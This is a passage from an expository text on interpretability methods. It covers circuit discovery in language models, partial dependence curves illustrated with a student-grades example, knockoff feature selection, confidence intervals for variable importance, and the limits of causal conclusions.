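The team then compared variants of the same task, such as questions about the first or the eighth object in a list. Of 136 pairs of variants, there were 43 in which each circuit worked on the other's examples, 86 in which only one did, and seven in which neither did. The seven are the clearest evidence of different mechanisms, because when only one circuit works on both variants, it may just include extra parts that the harder variant needs. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports a more extreme case in GPT-2, where circuits from two groups of sentence templates for the same task had almost no connections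 in common.

Rai and colleagues suggest clustering examples by their individual scores before averaging, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with heatmaps. Clustering put the variants in different clusters in all seven of the clearest cases, but the clusters' circuits clearly separated the variants in only four. Random groups of examples showed a boundary in two. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. The team also told the algorithm how many variants there were, which a researcher with an unfamiliar dataset wouldn't know.

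### Comparing the average with individual examples

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, directly measured how well a task-level circuit describes single examples. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples in six tasks and five models, keeping the top 10% of parts. They then built each task's circuit from the parts that appeared in at least half of its examples' circuits. They did this once with large components (attention heads and whole blocks of neurons) and once with individual neurons.

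With large components, the task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit. But these circuits were not very specific to their tasks, since removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With single neurons, the circuits were specific to their tasks but covered a median of just 3.9% of each example's circuit. Removing the few shared neurons still generally lowered accuracy much more than removing random ones.

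These figures come from one scoring method. A second method gave similar coverage but selected different components, and the choice of method affected the selection more than the choice of task did. The two methods' component circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

Researchers can also start from single prompts and combine the results. Grouping units by hand used to be the slowest step. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model group the units, and it found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts about capitals. They then annotated 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia text and had another model flag the interesting ones for people to examine.

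*Circuit-Diff* (2026) instead combines a unit's scores Φ over m phrasings of the same fact with a power mean,

(1/m · Σ Φ^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Setting ρ to ½ favours units that recur across phrasings, while setting it to 2 favours units with a strong effect on any one of them. Suppose one unit scores 1 on each of four phrasings and another scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the rest. Their ordinary averages are both 1. With ρ = ½, the first unit still averages 1 but the second averages 0.25. With ρ = 2, the second averages 2 and the first remains at 1. Reporting both scores therefore distinguishes a moderate effect on every phrasing from a large effect on one. But the method first discards any unit whose effect changes direction between phrasings, so it can't identify a unit that helps with one phrasing and hurts with another.

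## Student grades: when a dataset-level summary answers the question

Circuits averaged over many prompts often described single prompts poorly, but averaging loses nothing of interest when the question is about the average itself. *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) works through one such question, how students' mathematics grades relate to their grades in Portuguese. Its imaginary researcher, Laura, has real data on students at Portuguese schools, with 32 attributes that include age, parents' education and grades on a scale from 0 to 20.

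### A slope and a neural network

Laura first fits a straight line:

predicted mathematics grade = 10.46 + 0.77 · (Portuguese grade − 12.55).

The model predicts a mathematics grade of 10.46 (95% confidence interval 10.05 to 10.88) for a student with the average Portuguese grade of 12.55. Each extra point in Portuguese goes with 0.77 more points in mathematics (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.91). If the relationship is a straight line, Laura can get her answer from the model.

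She then trains a three-layer neural network on all the features. The mean squared error on test students falls from 16.0 to 8.9, so the typical error falls from about 4 points to about 3. The network also has many more features to work with, so the improvement doesn't show that the line had the wrong shape.

No weight in the network corresponds to the 0.77. The effect of any one weight depends on all the others, so it may raise the prediction for some students and lower it for others. Freiesleben and colleagues doubt that researchers can solve this by finding a meaning for each part of a network. They propose treating the whole network as an approximate description of the data and calculating the answer from its predictions.

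### Five steps from question to answer

Their procedure has five steps:

1. Write the scientific question as a formula.
2. Check that the best possible predictor could answer it.
3. Design a summary that would give the right answer if the model were the best possible one.
4. Estimate the summary from the available data.
5. Work out how uncertain the estimate is.

If Y is the mathematics grade and Xₚ the Portuguese grade, Laura wants to know E[Y | Xₚ], the average mathematics grade of students with a given Portuguese grade.

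The second step depends on how she trained the network. The best possible predictor under squared error is m(X) = E[Y | X], the average mathematics grade of students who share all the features X. Under absolute error it would be the median, which doesn't determine the average. Laura used squared error, so she only has to get from an average given all the features to an average given one. A standard rule of probability allows this:

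E[Y | Xₚ] = E[ E[Y | X] | Xₚ ] = E[ m(X) | Xₚ ].

She takes the students with a given Portuguese grade and averages the best predictions for them. To do this, she needs to know how the other features are distributed among those students.

For the third step, she replaces the best predictor m with her network m̂:

g(x) = E[ m̂(X) | Xₚ = x ].

Plotting this against x gives the conditional partial dependence curve. If the network is close to the best predictor, the curve is close to the right answer.

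The better-known partial dependence curve uses all the students at every point. To compute its value at x, we set every student's Portuguese grade to x, leave their other features unchanged, and average the model's predictions. To see how the two curves differ, suppose half of the students have a Portuguese grade of 10 and half have 15. The model predicts a mathematics grade of 14 for students who study a lot and 9 for the rest, whatever their Portuguese grade.

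| Portuguese grade | Share who study a lot | Conditional curve | Ordinary curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 10 | 11.5 |
| 15 | 80% | 13 | 11.5 |

The ordinary curve is flat because the model doesn't use the Portuguese grade. The conditional curve rises because students with better Portuguese grades study more. Laura asked how the grades are related, which only the conditional curve shows.

In the fourth step, Laura averages the network's predictions for the students with each Portuguese grade. Some grades are rare, so she adds six copies of the data in which she shifts every Portuguese grade by 1, 2 or 3 points up or down. She justifies the shifts by saying that students' performance varies from day to day and teachers don't grade consistently. With these copies, the estimate at grade 10 includes students whose real grades ranged from 7 to 13, which is quite wide on a 20-point scale.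 If she added copies for every possible shift, each student would count at every grade and she would get the ordinary curve instead.

The fifth step deals with two sources of error, the network's difference from the best predictor and the limited number of students Laura can average over. Freiesleben and colleagues estimate how much the curve varies when they resample the data and retrain the network, and draw 95% confidence bands around the curve. The bands are narrow for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17, where the mathematics grade rises clearly. They are wide below 8 and above 17, where there are few students, so although the curve looks flatter there, the true relationship could be quite different. Most of the uncertainty comes from the network, so more training data would help.

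The bands may be too narrow because resampling one dataset can underestimate the variation between datasets. They also rely on the assumption that the training procedure would produce the best predictor on average, which nobody can test.

Laura could also have answered her question without a model, by averaging the recorded mathematics grades for each Portuguese grade. Freiesleben and colleagues don't claim that machine learning is necessary in this example. They recommend it when the features are easy to collect but the target is hard to measure or becomes known only later, and advise against it when there is a more reliable way to get the answer.

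### Auditing a model and learning from it

Which curve to use also depends on whether the goal is a model audit or scientific inference. An auditor checking whether the model uses the Portuguese grade should look at the ordinary curve, which correctly shows that it doesn't, while a scientist studying how the grades are related needs the conditional curve.

Freiesleben and colleagues describe auditors and scientists as having opposite attitudes to the model. An auditor looks for faults by comparing the model with facts or standards they already have, while a scientist hopes to learn something new from it and therefore has to trust it. Auditors can reasonably test a model on combinations of feature values that never occur in reality, such as a January day with July heat, because a faulty sensor might produce one. Scientists should avoid such combinations, because they can't learn anything about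 the world from the resulting predictions. But scientists also need audits, since they have no reason to trust an unchecked model.

*Interpretable machine learning: definitions, methods, and applications* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) describes a case where the same finding has a different meaning in each of the two kinds of explanation. Researchers trained a model on 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who would die, so that a hospital could treat those at highest risk first. The model summed a separate curve for each feature and terms for pairs of features, so the researchers could inspect each part. It predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma.

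Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the patients with asthma had died less often because they received aggressive care. The model had learned a real association in the records, but a hospital that used it would have endangered these patients by moving them down the list. A dataset-level summary was enough to find the fault because it affected patients with asthma as a group.

### Populations, subgroups and individuals

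Murdoch and colleagues also distinguish dataset-level from prediction-level interpretation, and expect people to need different things from the same model. A doctor diagnosing one patient is asking a different question from an engineer checking whether an image classifier discriminates by race.

Freiesleben and colleagues sort scientific questions in a similar way and match them with methods. The table applies their scheme to the grades and adds a question about a subgroup.

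| Question | Concerns | Method |
|---|---|---|
| What is the average mathematics grade of students with a given Portuguese grade? | Population | Conditional partial dependence curve |
| How much worse would predictions be without the Portuguese grade? | Population | Conditional importance |
| Is the relationship the same for students whose parents went to university? | Subgroup | A separate curve for each group |
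| How does the best estimate for this student depend on the Portuguese grade, given the student's other features? | Individual | ICE curve |
| Under what similar, realistic conditions would this student's predicted grade be 15? | Individual | Counterfactual explanation |

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how the model's prediction for one student changes as one feature varies and the student's other features stay fixed. The partial dependence curve is the average of these curves over all the students.

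In 2022, Freiesleben and colleagues knew of no method for measuring how much worse the prediction for one individual would be without a given feature. Amoukou and Brunel's regional method now measures this before it groups the examples.

Researchers disagree on whether interpretations of a subgroup are dataset-level or local. Murdoch and colleagues count relationships within a subpopulation as dataset-level. Allen, Gan and Zheng (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery*, count interpretations of part of the data as local, like those of single examples. The label matters less than the choice of examples to average over. Averaging over only the steroids could reveal that epoxides behave differently in them, which an average over all compounds could not.

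Allen and colleagues report that scientists mostly use global interpretations to make discoveries, because these reflect all the data. They see a growing role for local interpretations in precision medicine, where researchers look for the genes that matter in each patient or in groups of similar patients. In one of their examples, researchers discovered breast cancer subtypes in 2000 by clustering patterns of gene activity, and doctors could then base treatment on a patient's subtype.

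Laura's line puts the average mathematics grade of students who are average in Portuguese between 10.05 and 10.88. For a single student, the line is typically off by about 4 points, and even the network is off by about 3. These errors largely cancel in the average, so a model can give precise answers about students in general and still be of little use to a teacher who wants to predict one student's grade.

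Drawing a general conclusion from one individual is also risky. Murdoch and colleagues show a report on "Mr. Z", whom a classifier rated as likely to be arrested in future. Race had the highest importance score of his features, and they conclude that the classifier discriminates by race. The report is good evidence about the prediction for Mr. Z, but an auditor would need similar scores for many people to find out how often race affects the classifier's predictions, and in which direction.

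### Knockoffs: limiting the share of false selections

Laura chose her feature in advance, but geneticists may start with hundreds of thousands of features and want a list of the ones that matter. Such lists can change a lot depending on which patients are chosen. Stability selection limits the expected number of false selections. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) instead limits the expected share of the list that is false. It counts a selection as false if the feature adds no information about the target once all the other features are known.

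Their method gives every feature an artificial copy, called a knockoff, to compete against:

1. Generate the knockoffs without looking at the target. They must mimic the relationships among the features so well that swapping any features with their knockoffs would leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged.
2. Train a model, such as the lasso, on the features and knockoffs together.
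3. Give each feature the score W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its knockoff|.
4. Choose the highest share of false selections to accept, q, and find the smallest positive threshold t for which

   (1 + number of scores at or below −t) / (number of scores at or above t) ≤ q.

5. Select every feature with a score of at least t.

An irrelevant feature is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so its score is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative scores is therefore a cautious estimate of how many irrelevant features have large positive ones. Suppose q is 10%, 40 features score 0.5 or more, and three score −0.5 or less. The ratio is (1 + 3)/40 = 10%, so the researcher can select all 40. When q is 10%, the method selects either no features or at least ten, because even with no negative scores the ratio for nine would be 1/9, or 11%.

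The limit applies to the average share of errors over repeated studies, so any one list can exceed it. It holds for any number of features and any relationship between the features and the target, but the researcher must know the joint distribution of the features. Candès and colleagues argue that this distribution is often easier to learn than the features' relationship to the target, because data on the features alone may be plentiful.

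Ordinary significance tests can fail badly with this many features. In simulations of logistic regression with 500 examples and 200 features, an irrelevant feature had a p-value below 5% about 17% to 19% of the time, instead of the expected 5%.

Knockoffs work less well when features are highly correlated. If two features have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and both have the same correlation with their own knockoffs, that second correlation must be at least 0.8. A feature is hard to distinguish from a knockoff this similar to it, so the method will miss many relevant features.

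Candès and colleagues applied the method to genetic data on 1,917 people with Crohn's disease, an inflammatory bowel disease, and 2,996 healthy people. The data covered 377,749 places where people's DNA commonly differs by a single letter. Neighbouring variants are often almost identical across people, so the team grouped correlated variants and tested one representative from each group. They chose the representatives using data from 20% of the people. They made twice as many discoveries as the original study of the same data, although each discovery identifies a group of variants rather than a single variant.

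The evidence that the extra discoveries are real comes from simulations, not from the higher count. The team kept the real genetic data but simulated who had the disease, so they knew which variants mattered. The share of false selections stayed near or below the 10% target, even when they deliberately distorted their correlation estimates.

The guarantee doesn't cover relevant features that the method misses. With lasso scores, the method would usually miss both features in the XOR problem, because they don't help a linear model predict the outcome. Scores from a nonlinear model could find them, and the guarantee would still hold.

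Candès and colleagues also propose a slower test. It replaces one feature at a time with random values that fit the other features, and checks how often the replacements seem as important as the original. In a comparison with 600 features, it found more of the relevant ones than knockoffs did, but it took about three years of computing time, while knockoffs took six hours.

### Confidence intervals for importance

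A selected list doesn't show how much each feature matters. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, define importance as a property of the population, so that it makes sense to estimate it and give a confidence interval. For a set of features S,

importance of S = V(f₀) − V(f₀,₋S).

Here V measures how well a function predicts, f₀ is the best function of all the features, and f₀,₋S is the best one that ignores S. If V is the share of variance explained, the heartbeat channel in the brain imaging example has an importance of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The definition doesn't depend on any particular model, so two teams that use different models are still estimating the same number. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) uses the same definition.

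The usual confidence interval fails when a feature's true importance is zero. The interval assumes that the difference between the two trained models' errors varies enough across examples to follow a normal distribution, but here the models make almost the same predictions, so their errors barely differ on any example. Williamson and colleagues avoid this problem by evaluating the two models on separate data. According to *Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026), this makes it much harder to detect features that do matter.

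### Semi-knockoffs

Many tests that work with any kind of model have to hold back some of the data, which leaves less for training. Semi-knockoffs avoid this by comparing two artificial versions of a feature, instead of comparing the feature with one artificial version:

1. Predict the feature from all the other features.
2. Predict it again from the other features and the target.
3. Turn each set of predictions into an artificial version of the feature by adding randomly chosen prediction errors from the same regression.
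4. Run the trained model with each version and compare its errors.

If the feature is irrelevant, the target doesn't help to predict it, so the two versions have the same distribution and neither should give consistently smaller errors. If it is relevant, the second version is closer to the original, and the model should make smaller errors with it. A standard paired test on the errors gives a p-value. Researchers can also use the differences in error as scores and apply the knockoff threshold.

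In one simulation with 300 examples and 50 features, only one feature affected the target, and an irrelevant feature had a correlation of about 0.9 with it. Semi-knockoffs detected the relevant feature more often than any other method tested, provided they used five random draws per example. The team also tried the method on breast cancer data, where nobody knows which features are truly relevant. They added an irrelevant artificial feature and found that the method kept its error rate under control. This check is useful, but one artificial feature can't represent all the ways a real one might mislead.

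The exact guarantee assumes the researcher knows the true averages behind the two predictions. In practice, the researcher has to estimate them with regressions. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that, for irrelevant features, the version with estimated averages becomes more like the version with true averages as the data grow, under conditions that include regularised regressions. They only conjecture that the error control carries over to the estimated version.

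They recommend simple regressions but acknowledge that these may miss complicated relationships. XOR is one example. Each input is the XOR of the other input and the target, but it is uncorrelated with either one alone. In a linear regression, the target would therefore not help predict the input, so the test would miss the relationship even if the model being studied had learned XOR perfectly.

### Importance to one trained model

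Another method measures a different kind of importance. *LOCO-AdaMP* (Cheng and Zheng, 2026) distinguishes population importance, which concerns the process that produced the data, from importance to one trained model. For example, each of the XOR inputs is essential for predicting the target in the population, but neither has any importance to a linear model.

Their method builds on LAMPS, the minipatch method that gradually samples useful features more often. Cheng and Zheng use its final collection of small models as the predictor. They get the intervals almost for free, because LAMPS already measures how much the error on each example rises without the models that used feature j. If d is the average rise over N examples and s is its standard deviation, the 90% confidence interval is

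d ± 1.645 · s/√N.

They prove that such intervals have the right coverage in large samples when the loss is squared error, under conditions on the stability and number of the small models. In simulations the coverage was mostly correct, with a few results slightly below 90%.

The importance this method measures depends partly on the training procedure. In the simulations, the population stayed the same from round to round, but the strongest feature became more important because the procedure sampled it more often. The noise feature started with low importance, so the procedure seldom sampled it and its importance stayed low.

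Cheng and Zheng tested the method on gene activity in brain tissue from 507 participants in studies of ageing. They used 86 genes to predict a score for cognitive ability. Over ten random splits of the data, the predictor's error was about 20% to 30% lower than with earlier LOCO methods. Two genes were significant in all ten splits and a third in one. A random forest using only those two genes predicted better than one using any of the short lists from the other methods.

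This is good evidence that the two genes are useful for prediction in these data. It is weaker evidence of stability, because each training set contained 70% of the same group of people, so any two training sets shared about 70% of their members. The intervals also describe one predictor, whereas whether the genes matter for Alzheimer's disease is a question about the population. Cheng and Zheng acknowledge that researchers who use the intervals to answer that question are treating importance to the predictor as a stand-in for importance in the population.

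### Association and cause

Laura's curve doesn't show whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve mathematics grades. In the constructed example, students who study a lot do better in both subjects, so the conditional curve rises even if Portuguese has no effect on mathematics. The curve also couldn't show whether a particular student would have done better in mathematics with tutoring at a younger age.

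The ordinary partial dependence curve can sometimes answer the question about tutoring. Freiesleben and colleagues note that it matches a standard formula for causal effects if the model is the best possible predictor and the other features meet the backdoor criterion. Roughly, the other features must account for every common cause of the two grades and must not include anything that the Portuguese grade itself affects. If study time is the only common cause, the flat curve in the example is correct, and tutoring in Portuguese would not help. This qualifies their view that summaries for scientific inference should use only realistic combinations of features, because the ordinary curve correctly shows the causal effect here, while the conditional curve shows the association.

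Checking the condition requires knowledge from outside the data, and researchers can reasonably disagree about it. Murdoch and colleagues discuss the lawsuit over whether Harvard discriminated against Asian applicants. Harvard's own research office had fitted a logistic regression and found a coefficient of −0.418 for Asian applicants who weren't from low-income families, with a p-value below 0.001. Their odds of admission were therefore about 34% lower than those of otherwise similar applicants. When Harvard's expert later accounted for certain other variables, the effect was no longer significant. The plaintiffs' expert built on the original analysis and concluded that Harvard used race unfairly.

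Murdoch and colleagues consider both sides' analyses flawed, because such tests can establish an association at best. A confidence interval wouldn't have settled the matter either, because it accounts for chance variation in the sample but not for a poor choice of variables.

### Poor models

A summary can also be wrong because the model is wrong. If Laura had fitted a straight line to a relationship that rises and then falls, the slope could be close to zero, and a narrow confidence interval would make that wrong answer look more certain.

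Test error is an incomplete guide to this problem. The network's typical error of 3 points could mean that it has missed part of the relationship, or that the recorded features don't determine a student's grade. In the second case, the network could still be the best possible predictor, and the curve could be exactly right. A low average error can be misleading too, because a model may do much worse on one class than on the rest, as Murdoch and colleagues warn. They also warn against interpreting a model that changes dramatically when it trains on slightly less data.

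They recommend outside checks, such as a further experiment, particularly when accuracy isn't very high. In one of their examples, researchers trained random forests on fruit fly embryo data and looked for combinations of features that repeatedly appeared together in the trees. The researchers identified gene interactions with 80% accuracy and listed more complicated interactions for biologists to investigate.
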